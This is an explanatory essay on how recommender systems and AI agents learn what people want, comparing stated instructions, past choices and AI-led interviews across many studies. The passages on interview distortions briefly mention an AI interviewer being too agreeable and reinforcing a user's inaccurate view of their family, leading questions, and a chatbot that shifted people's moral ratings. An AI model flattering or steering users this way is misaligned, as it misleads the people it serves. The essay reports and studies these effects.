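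Facebook asks a different question about its short videos: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" When its earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, the user's rating agreed only 48.3% of the time, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

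Both companies report that satisfaction and engagement improved together. That may often happen, since irrelevant videos are neither enjoyable nor engaging. But a company is unlikely to adopt and publicise a change that makes people use its app less, so published results probably overstate how often the two improve together.

### Choosing a question that predicts behaviour

The choice of question can bring back the assumption that behaviour shows what people want. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a large platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it.

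The researchers, who work at Meta, tested whether each answer helped predict whether the person would come back the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, while neither of the other answers made a significant difference. When Meta used predicted answers about returning to adjust its ranking for 14 days, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

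The question about returning is the best of the three for predicting returns, but that doesn't make it the best measure of what people want. A smoker could accurately predict smoking tomorrow and still want to quit. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to measuring whether the viewer endorses the result, and it may have failed to predict returns because people go back to things they don't think are worth their time.

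### The case against relying on what users say

Some stated wishes may mainly describe the person a user would like to be. Someone who asks for more science and less gossip may ignore the science posts they are shown. People may also give answers that make them look good, especially about news and politics.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this second problem by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants favoured accuracy and diversity, and considered the results more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. But people may choose worthier news for someone else than they would read themselves. The study also excluded people whose choices matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is.

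Even users who answer sincerely may be unable to describe what they want. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues against replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often know which option they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. It recommends using stated preferences alongside behaviour and other signals, such as what people search for. The objection is stronger against asking users for general rules than against asking them about a video they have just watched.

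Written descriptions of a feed also leave things out. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* by Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), 400 people described a feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. Some then answered follow-up questions about details they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a humorous feed. Of those who did, 48% preferred the feed built from the fuller description and 29% preferred the one built from their original. People may therefore be disappointed by a feed they sincerely asked for because their request was incomplete.

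People might not use a feed built on their better intentions. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving 6,488 people recommendations based on either their actual preferences or their ideal ones. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, were more likely to consider their time well spent, and were willing to pay more.

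A drop in clicks can mean that a feed is serving its users better or that they have stopped using it. In the worked example, a user who goes from 19 items a visit to 10 gains nine points of welfare, while one who stops visiting gets nothing from the feed. A company could tell these cases apart by giving people each feed for several weeks and then asking which one they want to keep. Their choice would have real consequences, and they would make it after trying both feeds and when they weren't in the middle of a video.

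## Telling an AI agent what you want or showing it past choices

Someone who hands a decision to an AI agent can either write down what they want or let the agent look at their past choices. Ellis and Huang tested which works better by having people do both. They published results for 147 people in April 2026 and for 267 people on 29 September.

### Playing for real money

The participants, American adults recruited online, began with 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. One pair offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. The gamble pays $3.20 on average, but a cautious person might still take the $3. In a few pairs, one lottery was plainly better. Others had up to four prizes in each lottery, and neither lottery was obviously better.

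Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They spent at least a minute on this and could look back at their 13 choices, but saw no sample instructions to copy. They also decided whether another agent should get their instructions or the record of their choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers did not tell them that the agents would be scored against these new choices, so participants had no reason to make the choices fit their instructions.

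Participants received $5 for finishing, plus a bonus from one lottery. A computer drew one of four sets of 13 choices and played out one choice from that set. The sets were the participant's own choices, those of the agent given instructions, those of the agent given past choices, and those of whichever agent the participant had picked. Vague instructions could therefore cost the participant money, though usually only a few dollars.

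### How well the agents predicted people

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person still predicted their choices clearly better than chance, because people agree about many lotteries. Giving the agent written instructions raised its accuracy by six percentage points, and showing it past choices instead raised it by nine, so the instructions gave two-thirds as much improvement. The difference between the two amounts to about two extra correct predictions for every five people.

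An agent shown only two well-chosen choices did as well as one given the written instructions. Making two choices between lotteries takes less effort than writing a paragraph, which is a strong argument for asking people to choose. But someone has to know which two choices will distinguish people with different preferences. That is feasible for lotteries, which economists have studied for decades, but much harder for an unfamiliar kind of task.

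No agent could have come close to 100%. Ellis and Huang adapted several of their lotteries from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), in which 80 students chose from the same pairs three times, with other questions in between. Between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once on each of the four hard pairs, compared with at most 6% on the six easier pairs.

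Those figures imply a rough limit on how accurately answers to hard questions can be predicted. About 46% of students changed their answer on a typical hard pair. When a student gives one answer twice and the other once, only one of the three possible pairs of answers matches, so two answers to the same hard question matched about 69% of the time (1 − 0.46 × 2/3). If all students were equally inconsistent, the best possible predictor would be right about 81% of the time on these questions. It would be right less often if some students never changed their answers and others answered at random. Most of Ellis and Huang's questions had no obvious answer, so 74% may be a large part of what was achievable.

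Some of the wavering was also intentional. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked students the same question three times in a row and told them so in advance, 71% still changed their answer at least once. Most of these students said they did it deliberately, often to spread their bets. In an earlier part of the experiment, 29% had paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin toss decide. If someone deliberately varies their choices, an agent that always picks the lottery they choose most often misses part of what they want.

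### Why the instructions fell short

Ellis and Huang blame the participants' writing more than the agent's reading of it. Their best evidence is in the last row of the table. Claude was given a participant's 13 choices and the same directions for writing instructions, and an agent using its description predicted new choices almost as well as one using the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, though the ones participants wrote didn't.

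In the April version, the researchers also gave an agent each person's instructions and had it predict the 13 choices that person had made before writing the instructions. It was right 69% of the time, about as often as for the new choices. The participants had those earlier choices on screen as they wrote, so a change of mind between the two rounds can't be the main reason the agent predicted wrongly from their instructions.

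Claude, though, was summarising a record of behaviour, while the participants may have been describing how they thought they ought to choose. Someone who writes "go for the best average payout" and then repeatedly takes the certain $3 may have described their choices badly, or may have sincerely meant to choose that way. In the kidney study, too, people's accounts of their rules did not always match the rules researchers inferred from their choices.

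Writing such a description can be hard for a language model too. When the researchers repeated the April analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the descriptions it wrote were no more useful than the ones people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 did better when it worked from Claude's descriptions.

### Allais-type choices

Past choices were most useful for people who made a kind of inconsistent choice named after the economist Maurice Allais. Participants chose between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, and also between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four.

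Under expected utility, the standard economic theory of risk, a person multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and picks the lottery with the highest total. If getting nothing is worth zero, someone who takes the certain $3 must have

value of $3 > 0.8 × value of $4

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × value of $3 > 0.2 × value of $4

The same person should therefore prefer the 25% chance of $3. In many experiments, people instead take the certain $3 in the first pair and the chance of $4 in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

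The other pattern, the common consequence effect, involves a third pair: $3 for certain, or a lottery with a 75% chance of $3, a 20% chance of $4 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options contain a 75% chance of $3. If that shared 75% chance pays nothing instead, the pair becomes the choice between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Under the theory, changing a part that both options share shouldn't affect the choice, but people often switch.

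Ellis and Huang put two such sets of three questions in the first round and counted how many of four possible switches each person made, in either direction. In the April version, 24% of people made no switches, and both agents predicted that group about equally well. For each additional switch, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower for the agent with instructions and 2.2 points lower for the agent with past choices.

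One explanation is that a consistent person can state a single rule, such as "take the safer option unless the other pays much more". Someone who prefers a sure payoff but gambles when both options are risky needs a rule with an exception, and may not have noticed the exception.

Another explanation is that many of the switches were slips. Suppose someone always prefers the safer option but slips on one choice in five. All three choices in a set would match 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and this would happen in both sets 27% of the time. This person would make at least one Allais-type switch 73% of the time, even with no unusual attitude to risk. The actual share in the April data was 76%.

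Economists still disagree about how much of the pattern is real. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 900 people put a value on lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that valuation tests are themselves biased. They applied a stricter test to existing data and found the effect highly prevalent.

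Slips alone don't easily explain why instructions lost more accuracy than past choices did, because an agent that learns from faulty choices should also become less accurate. But inattentive participants might choose erratically and also write instructions with little detail, which would produce the same pattern without any hidden exception to the rule.

### Picking the better agent

In the September data, past choices gave better predictions than written instructions for 46% of people, written instructions did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for 26%. This split doesn't necessarily mean that some people are naturally good at writing instructions and an agent should rely on what they write, while relying on past choices for everyone else.

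The split could easily come from luck, however. In the April data, the two agents made the same prediction 75% of the time, so the comparison between them usually rested on about three choices out of 13. The agent with past choices was right on roughly 58% of these disagreements. If that rate were the same for every participant, the agent with instructions would still be right on at least two out of three disagreements for about 38% of people. In the September data, it did better for 38% of people, leaving out ties (28 out of 74). The link with Allais-type choices is better evidence that people differ in which agent suits them better.

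Participants were poor at telling which agent would serve them better. Ellis and Huang found that among those for whom one agent did better, 56% had picked it, which was not significantly different from chance (p = 0.133). Luck partly decided which agent did better, so nobody could have picked it reliably, but participants did no better than if they had always handed over past choices, which would have been right 62% of the time.

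In the April version, 85% of people picked an agent that they expected to be at least as accurate as the other. But people who sent their instructions expected that agent to be 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the one given their choices, and it was actually 4.1 points less accurate. When asked to explain their decision, 77% mentioned the AI's ability and only half mentioned their own ability to communicate. Few had any way to correct their expectations, because they never saw an agent succeed or fail before deciding.

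If a settings page let users choose between describing themselves and sharing their history, many would therefore choose the less accurate option. They may still have good reasons to prefer instructions, such as privacy or wanting to stay in control. Only 12% of people in this experiment gave a reason other than getting the best result, but a record of lottery choices is much less sensitive than a record of purchases or messages.

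### When words and choices conflict

In the April version, Claude was right 72% of the time when given both instructions and past choices, compared with 75% with past choices alone and 71% with instructions alone. When the two sources pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 66% of the time, although the choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in 52% of such cases and did about as well with both sources as with choices alone.

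Other language models also give a lot of weight to what people say. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models predicted the decisions of 42 people at a Chinese university who had played a repeated game against AI agents. In each round, players could talk to the agent before choosing whether to cooperate or betray it for a higher score. When players said what they would do, they almost always promised to cooperate, and they broke 28% of those promises.

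Earlier decisions alone predicted the next one better than conversation alone, and combining the two brought no detectable improvement over decisions alone. In rounds where the player had announced a decision, adding the conversation raised accuracy only from 73% to 74%. The overall change was small because accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when players kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

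Players' announcements helped predict what they would do, but the models gave them too much weight. When players announced something they had not yet done in that game, they followed through 40% of the time. The models estimated the chance at 13% without the conversation and 69% with it. Zhang and colleagues recommend weighing a person's statement against their earlier decisions.

The players could win points by making false promises, whereas the lottery participants could only lose by misleading their own agent, so the participants' words deserved more trust. Following instructions can also be right when they predict a person's choices poorly. If a smoker tells a shopping agent never to buy cigarettes, past orders will predict the next purchase better than the instruction does, but an agent that relies on them will serve the smoker worse. Ellis and Huang accept that prioritizing explicit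 instructions may be desirable for safety.

### How far the lottery result goes

The experiment compared 13 answers with one set of written instructions. Nobody asked what the person meant by "reasonable risk", as an interviewer or a language model could have done. The results therefore show how well people brief an agent without help, and probably understate what they could tell it in conversation.

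The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. For two of the pairs, the researchers multiplied every prize by ten, so a prize of $4.70 became $47. In others, they changed the amounts or odds slightly. Past choices should be a good guide when the next decision is nearly a copy of an earlier one, but a good instruction can cover situations that have never come up. For example, a traveller with years of solo bookings can tell an agent that this trip is with a baby, which no past booking would reveal.

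Most importantly, the researchers scored the agents on whether they matched people's choices, and some of those choices may have been mistakes. One pair offered a 60% chance of $3 and otherwise $1, or a 70% chance of $4 and otherwise $2. The second lottery has higher prizes and a better chance of the larger one. If someone picked the first by accident, an agent that also picked it would score a point, and an agent that followed the instruction "get me the most money" would lose one. The same problem arises with Allais-type switches, which some people might want an agent to correct. Participants never said which agent's choices they would rather live with, so the experiment tests prediction but not endorsement.

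### Which emails people want help with

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when an assistant should offer to draft an email, a more ordinary subject for instructions than lotteries. They asked 50 people who regularly handle email at work to imagine being a project manager at a technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of incoming requests and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to, for a total of 750 comparisons.

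The 16 requests differed in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply took, how important the sender was, and whether they were routine. For example, a director needs an easy update to the figures on a slide within the hour, while the chief legal officer wants a detailed plan, which is harder to write, by the end of next month.

After making their choices, participants ranked urgency as the most important feature, with an average rank of 2.06 out of 4. But urgency did not predict their choices, as its correlation with how strongly they preferred help was about 0. Effort was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.597.

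Lai and colleagues then turned the rankings and the choices into simple scoring systems and checked how many of the 750 comparisons each one got right.

| System | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| All four features equal | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights based on choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

Always giving the more common answer would have been right 55.2% of the time, and the best machine-learning model reached 60.5%. Lai and colleagues conclude that stated preferences will actively mislead designers who rely on them.

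That claim is too strong. The system based on stated priorities got only nine fewer comparisons right than the one with equal weights, and 27 fewer than the one based on choices. The choice-based system also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same comparisons it was tested on. Contrary to what the researchers suggest, people didn't get their priorities backwards either. They ranked effort second, with an average of 2.18, almost level with urgency. The scoring system turned that tiny difference into weights of 40% and 30%.

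The system also applied the group's average ranking to everyone, so the study never tested whether a person's own ranking predicts that person's choices. The published error rates imply that the system chose the first request in the pair in about 715 of the 750 comparisons. This is probably because the system puts urgency first and the researchers' list begins with the eight urgent requests. Its score of 57.7% is therefore close to the score from always giving the more common answer.

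The ranking question may have been unclear, too. It asked how important each feature was "in terms of an email worth drafting", without mentioning AI. Someone could reasonably consider urgent emails the most worth writing and still prefer AI help with the laborious ones.

People mentioned urgency 20% of the time when they gave a reason straight after each choice, but 66% of them mentioned it when they looked back at the end of the study. Lai and colleagues suggest that deadlines are easy to remember and sound more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. Morris and colleagues found much better self-knowledge among people choosing homes, but they compared each person's reported weights with that person's own 100 choices. Fifteen choices are too few for that comparison.

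### Broad priorities and concrete requests

How well stated preferences match behaviour also depends on what people are asked to state. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who had said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models, usually comparing several answers to the same question.

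People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants had found strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on text-based measures of that quality. A researcher with only the text measures would have concluded that people don't know what they want. But a person who values factual answers may be rewarding whatever seems factual to them, which a count of words or figures won't capture.

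Participants' concrete requests predicted how they weighed concrete features better than their broad priorities did. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, while those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Broad priorities did not predict how much weight participants gave length.

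Even so, personal information barely helped predict which answers people would prefer. It improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general like. Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in the length they preferred, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure them well. People can state such a preference directly in one sentence. "No layovers over three hours" would probably help the traveller's agent more than a rating of 80 out of 100 for comfort.

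## Language models as interviewers

Someone writing instructions for an agent has to think of everything that might matter, but an interviewer can ask about what they left out. Language models have made interviewing easy because they can generate questions about any subject in ordinary language and base each one on the last answer.

### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test of the idea. They called it generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and defined the best way of asking as the one with the lowest total cost:

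total cost = α × user's effort + β × mismatch between the model's choices and the user's

The weights α and β set how much effort and mistakes matter. Suppose each minute of effort adds 1 to the total penalty and each percentage point of wrong predictions adds 0.5. Five minutes of questions that leave 20% of predictions wrong give a penalty of 5 + 10 = 15. A two-minute written description that leaves 30% wrong gives 2 + 15 = 17. If each percentage point adds only 0.2, the penalty is 9 for the questions and 8 for the description, so the user is better off writing the description.

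The interviewer was GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's. Earlier adaptive questionnaires calculated which question would be most informative, but Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer. It asked one of three kinds of question:

- an example case to judge, such as whether the user would read an invented article about fusion cuisine
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness
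- an open question, such as what hobbies the user has and why they appeal

In one session about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, GPT-4 asked whether it would be ethical to steal one for a starving child. The participant said yes, because it would help a child in need. GPT-4 then asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the shop closed. The participant said no, because that would damage the shop. The participant volunteered a reason each time, which yes and no answers alone would not contain.

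The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles people wanted to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when stealing bread is acceptable. Participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or wrote a short description of their preferences. In the article test, some labelled existing articles instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had provided.

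The researchers scored GPT-4 by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a yes at 80%, it scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. A second measure also rewarded methods that improved predictions early in the five minutes. GATE's questions beat written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on the first measure and 7 of 10 on the second.

That is a slim lead, since ten coin tosses give at least six heads 38% of the time. The result for yes-or-no questions was more convincing, as they did better than written descriptions in every setting, although the study was too small to establish this for moral judgements. People also found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

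For email addresses, written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. This may be noise, but some people wrote rules they didn't follow. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. That participant had probably described the addresses that came to mind, without meaning to exclude others. Asking about an example case could have revealed this before GPT-4 made its predictions. Example cases were the only type of question that clearly improved the predictions for email addresses.

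### Two hours about a person's life

GATE asked people about a subject and then predicted their preferences on that same subject. A much longer interview might give a model enough information about someone to predict their answers to questions the interviewer never asked.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours. It followed an existing script that moved from the person's life story to their views on society, and it made up its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

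A language model then predicted each person's survey answers. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics, such as age and political views | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
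| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85% for interviews. Park and colleagues had divided the model's accuracy by how often people repeated their own answers, so, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the model did not get 85% of the answers right. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises every method's score. On the same scale, giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

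A predictor could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. If people's errors are independent, the best possible predictor would be right between 80% and 89% of the time, depending on how evenly the errors are spread across questions.

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. It was 68.7% when the model got bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts, so accuracy depended more on the content of people's answers than on how they phrased them.

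The researchers had removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Even so, the transcripts contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and evidence from which the model could infer answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The interviews did not help the model predict choices with money at stake. In games that tested generosity and trust, predictions based on demographics were off by 0.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions based on interviews were off by 0.28, the same as assuming that everyone would make the average choice. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money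 or reputation is involved.

Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that builds AI simulations of people. The team has not released the interviews, partly to protect participants' privacy, so outsiders can't check how much each transcript revealed.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a language model that stands in for a particular person, and companies already sell them for market research. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well twins handle new topics. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions rather than interviews. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and compared each person with their twin.

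| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answers were to the person's. A twin that picks 6 on a seven-point scale when the person picks 5 scores 83%. By this measure, twins given hundreds of a person's answers as well as their demographics were barely more accurate than twins given demographics alone.

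The twins were somewhat better at ranking people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's did and relied on demographic stereotypes. The twins matched people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics better than they matched others. They expressed more trust in people and technology than the humans did, and their answers were too rational and too well informed. They also tended to give socially desirable answers, which is a serious fault in a system meant to learn what someone wants.

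In Park and colleagues' data, twins built from interviews and surveys did capture individuals. Their answers matched their own person's 73% of the time, and matched those of a model that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. This result and Peng and colleagues' can both be right, because Park and colleagues predicted views on subjects the interviews and surveys also touched on, such as politics, religion and family, while Peng and colleagues asked about topics further from anything in their profiles.

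A better language model probably wouldn't fix this alone. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and all performed modestly. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's real answers to each new question. Even with full profiles, its predictions correlated below 0.29 with the answers of people it hadn't been trained on. The 500 answers apparently didn't contain much of the information needed to predict the new ones.

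*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found the same gap with interviews. 46 adults typed answers to a language model's questions for about an hour, then said what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their choices with 40.0% accuracy from the full transcripts and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the other participants' most common answer was 40.7% accurate.

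Su and colleagues then had another model search the transcripts for the cause of each wrong prediction on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, raising its accuracy with two guesses per person from 33% to 54%. The interviews had revealed people's personalities, but not how they would choose between two things they cared about.

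Tailoring the questions didn't help much. For 26 participants, the researchers compared follow-up questions that the model adapted to the person with four fixed questions that everybody answered. Accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

In GATE, five minutes of questions about articles improved predictions about articles, but in another test, an hour of questions about someone's character did not improve predictions about dilemmas. The tests differ in other ways, but the results most likely differ because GATE's questions were about the decisions being predicted. A booking agent with a few minutes of a traveller's time should therefore ask about flights rather than the traveller's background.

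### AI interviews on a large scale

Researchers also use AI interviews to find out what large groups of people want. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked a set list of questions, including what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the results.

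Claude then put each person's main wish into one category. The largest category was doing better work (18.8%), followed by personal transformation (13.7%) and help with managing life (13.5%). Anthropic acknowledges that the participants already found AI useful enough to keep using it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have led people to dwell on the positive.

For *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a German study of views on migration, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,039 people to a spoken AI interview, a typed one or a choice between them, but could analyse only 571. They couldn't match about a quarter of the participants' interviews to their survey answers, because the matching relied on an identification number that people had to type in. Others, especially those who had to speak, did not finish. Most people who finished said the interview captured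 their views better than a standard survey, but many would still choose the survey next time. Typing was tiring, and people's typed answers grew shorter after about ten exchanges.

There is little evidence on how AI interviewers compare with human ones. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with a person or an AI about a time they had needed help with their studies. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts. In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. The answers were about equally specific, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

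The students gave longer answers to each question when the interviewer was human, though the difference may be due to chance. Only students with the AI interviewer skipped questions. The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and in one case producing long unrelated passages, so the researchers discarded its first four interviews.

### Whether the questions change the answers

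Many of Anthropic's participants first said they wanted to be more productive, for example by automating emails. When the interviewer asked what this would make possible, they named other goals, such as more time with family.

Both answers can be sincere, though the second may seem more real. The follow-up question asks for a purpose behind the first answer, and few people would say they want an empty inbox for its own sake. The answers are also useful for different things. A company can build an email assistant from the first, and learn from the second that saving time at work doesn't help people if their employer fills that time with more work. The category a person ended up in depended partly on whether the interviewer asked the follow-up question.

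Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions shifted people's opinions. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after only writing a description. They found no sign of a shift.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages, and with 20 to 30 people in each group, the test could easily miss a modest shift on any one case. Writing a description may also change what people think. Asking the same people before and after the interview would be a stronger test. In the Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot instructed to persuade people changed their moral ratings, and some of the change lasted two weeks.

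A question can also lead people to form preferences they didn't yet have. *Elicitive User Interfaces* by Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated screens, such as an event plan, and asked what they would change. They made 332 requests. Several said they wouldn't have thought of changing a screen that looked finished, and one said that after seeing a design, they couldn't think of anything better.

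The question prompted these preferences but didn't determine them. After seeing the same pie chart of a budget, one participant wanted more detail, another wanted a plain list, and a third didn't find the chart useful. This fits Slovic's view that people often build a preference while answering. It also means that people can form a new preference during an interview without getting it from the interviewer.

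People's own impressions can't settle whether an interview uncovered a preference or created it. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), an AI interviewed people about their taste in images. When asked whether the interview had deepened their understanding of their preferences, they gave ratings in the high 6s out of 7. They would probably feel the same way if the interview had helped to form those preferences.

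Leading questions are a more obvious risk. One of GPT-4's open questions about stealing bread was how the participant viewed the role of social structures in creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal. The question assumes that social structures do create such situations, so a participant who blames the thief would have to reject that assumption before answering.

Follow-up questions can contain assumptions too. In a chat screenshot in Guven and colleagues' paper, someone says they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition. They are then asked which specific event or experience at that age led them to it. There may have been no such event or experience, but as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed, people asked for a reason will usually give a plausible one.

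Researchers usually tell the model to stay neutral, as Wuttke and colleagues did. Their respondents rated the interviewer as impartial on average, but people may not notice a slanted question. Instructions that work with one model may also fail with the next. When Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a trial, the interviewer strayed off the subject and asked too many follow-up questions, so they switched back. If a company updates its model halfway through a study, some differences between early and late answers may come from the change of model.

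Either side can distort an interview by being too agreeable. A model that tries to please may accept a vague or mistaken answer that a good interviewer would question. About 11% of Anthropic's participants worried about AI being too agreeable, and one said Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of problems in their family.

The person may also go along with the model. In the moral graph interviews, one participant eventually accepted a summary that left out an important condition. A student in Japan told Anthropic's interviewer that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion". These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. Researchers could measure it by randomly giving half the participants the opposite wording of a yes-or-no question. If 70% agree that an agent should put price before comfort and 60% agree that it should put comfort before price, many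 are agreeing with whichever version the model gives them.

### What an interview gives away

Good follow-up questions draw out details that can identify the person answering. In December 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts from its trial, including 125 interviews with scientists, after removing some identifying information. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of these interviews mentioned published work. Using widely available AI tools, Li linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. In several cases, identifying the person required combining details from different answers, which the follow-up questions had drawn out.

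Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own skills. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details as a courtesy, not as a privacy safeguard. But people who agree to publication before an interview may not know how much the interviewer will get them to say.

For the larger study, Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the answers, and staff checked the quotations again before publication. Anthropic's privacy terms for interviews since late March 2026 allow it to share answers with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices people make during the session. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude.

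Privacy also affects reliability, because people may leave out embarrassing wishes if they expect others to read their answers. Guven and colleagues avoided sending their students' answers to an AI company by running a freely available model on their own server. The model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models in most AI interview studies. An assistant that asks about health, debts or marriage could similarly run on the user's own device, if a model that small can ask good enough questions.

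## Clarifying questions before an AI agent starts work

An agent about to start a job needs only the answers that affect that job, whereas an interviewer may want to know about a person's whole life. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information the agent needs to do what the person wants, and a clarifying question asks for that information. The traveller's request for the cheapest flight was underspecified, and a question about layovers would probably have prevented the bad booking.

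### Missing facts and missing preferences

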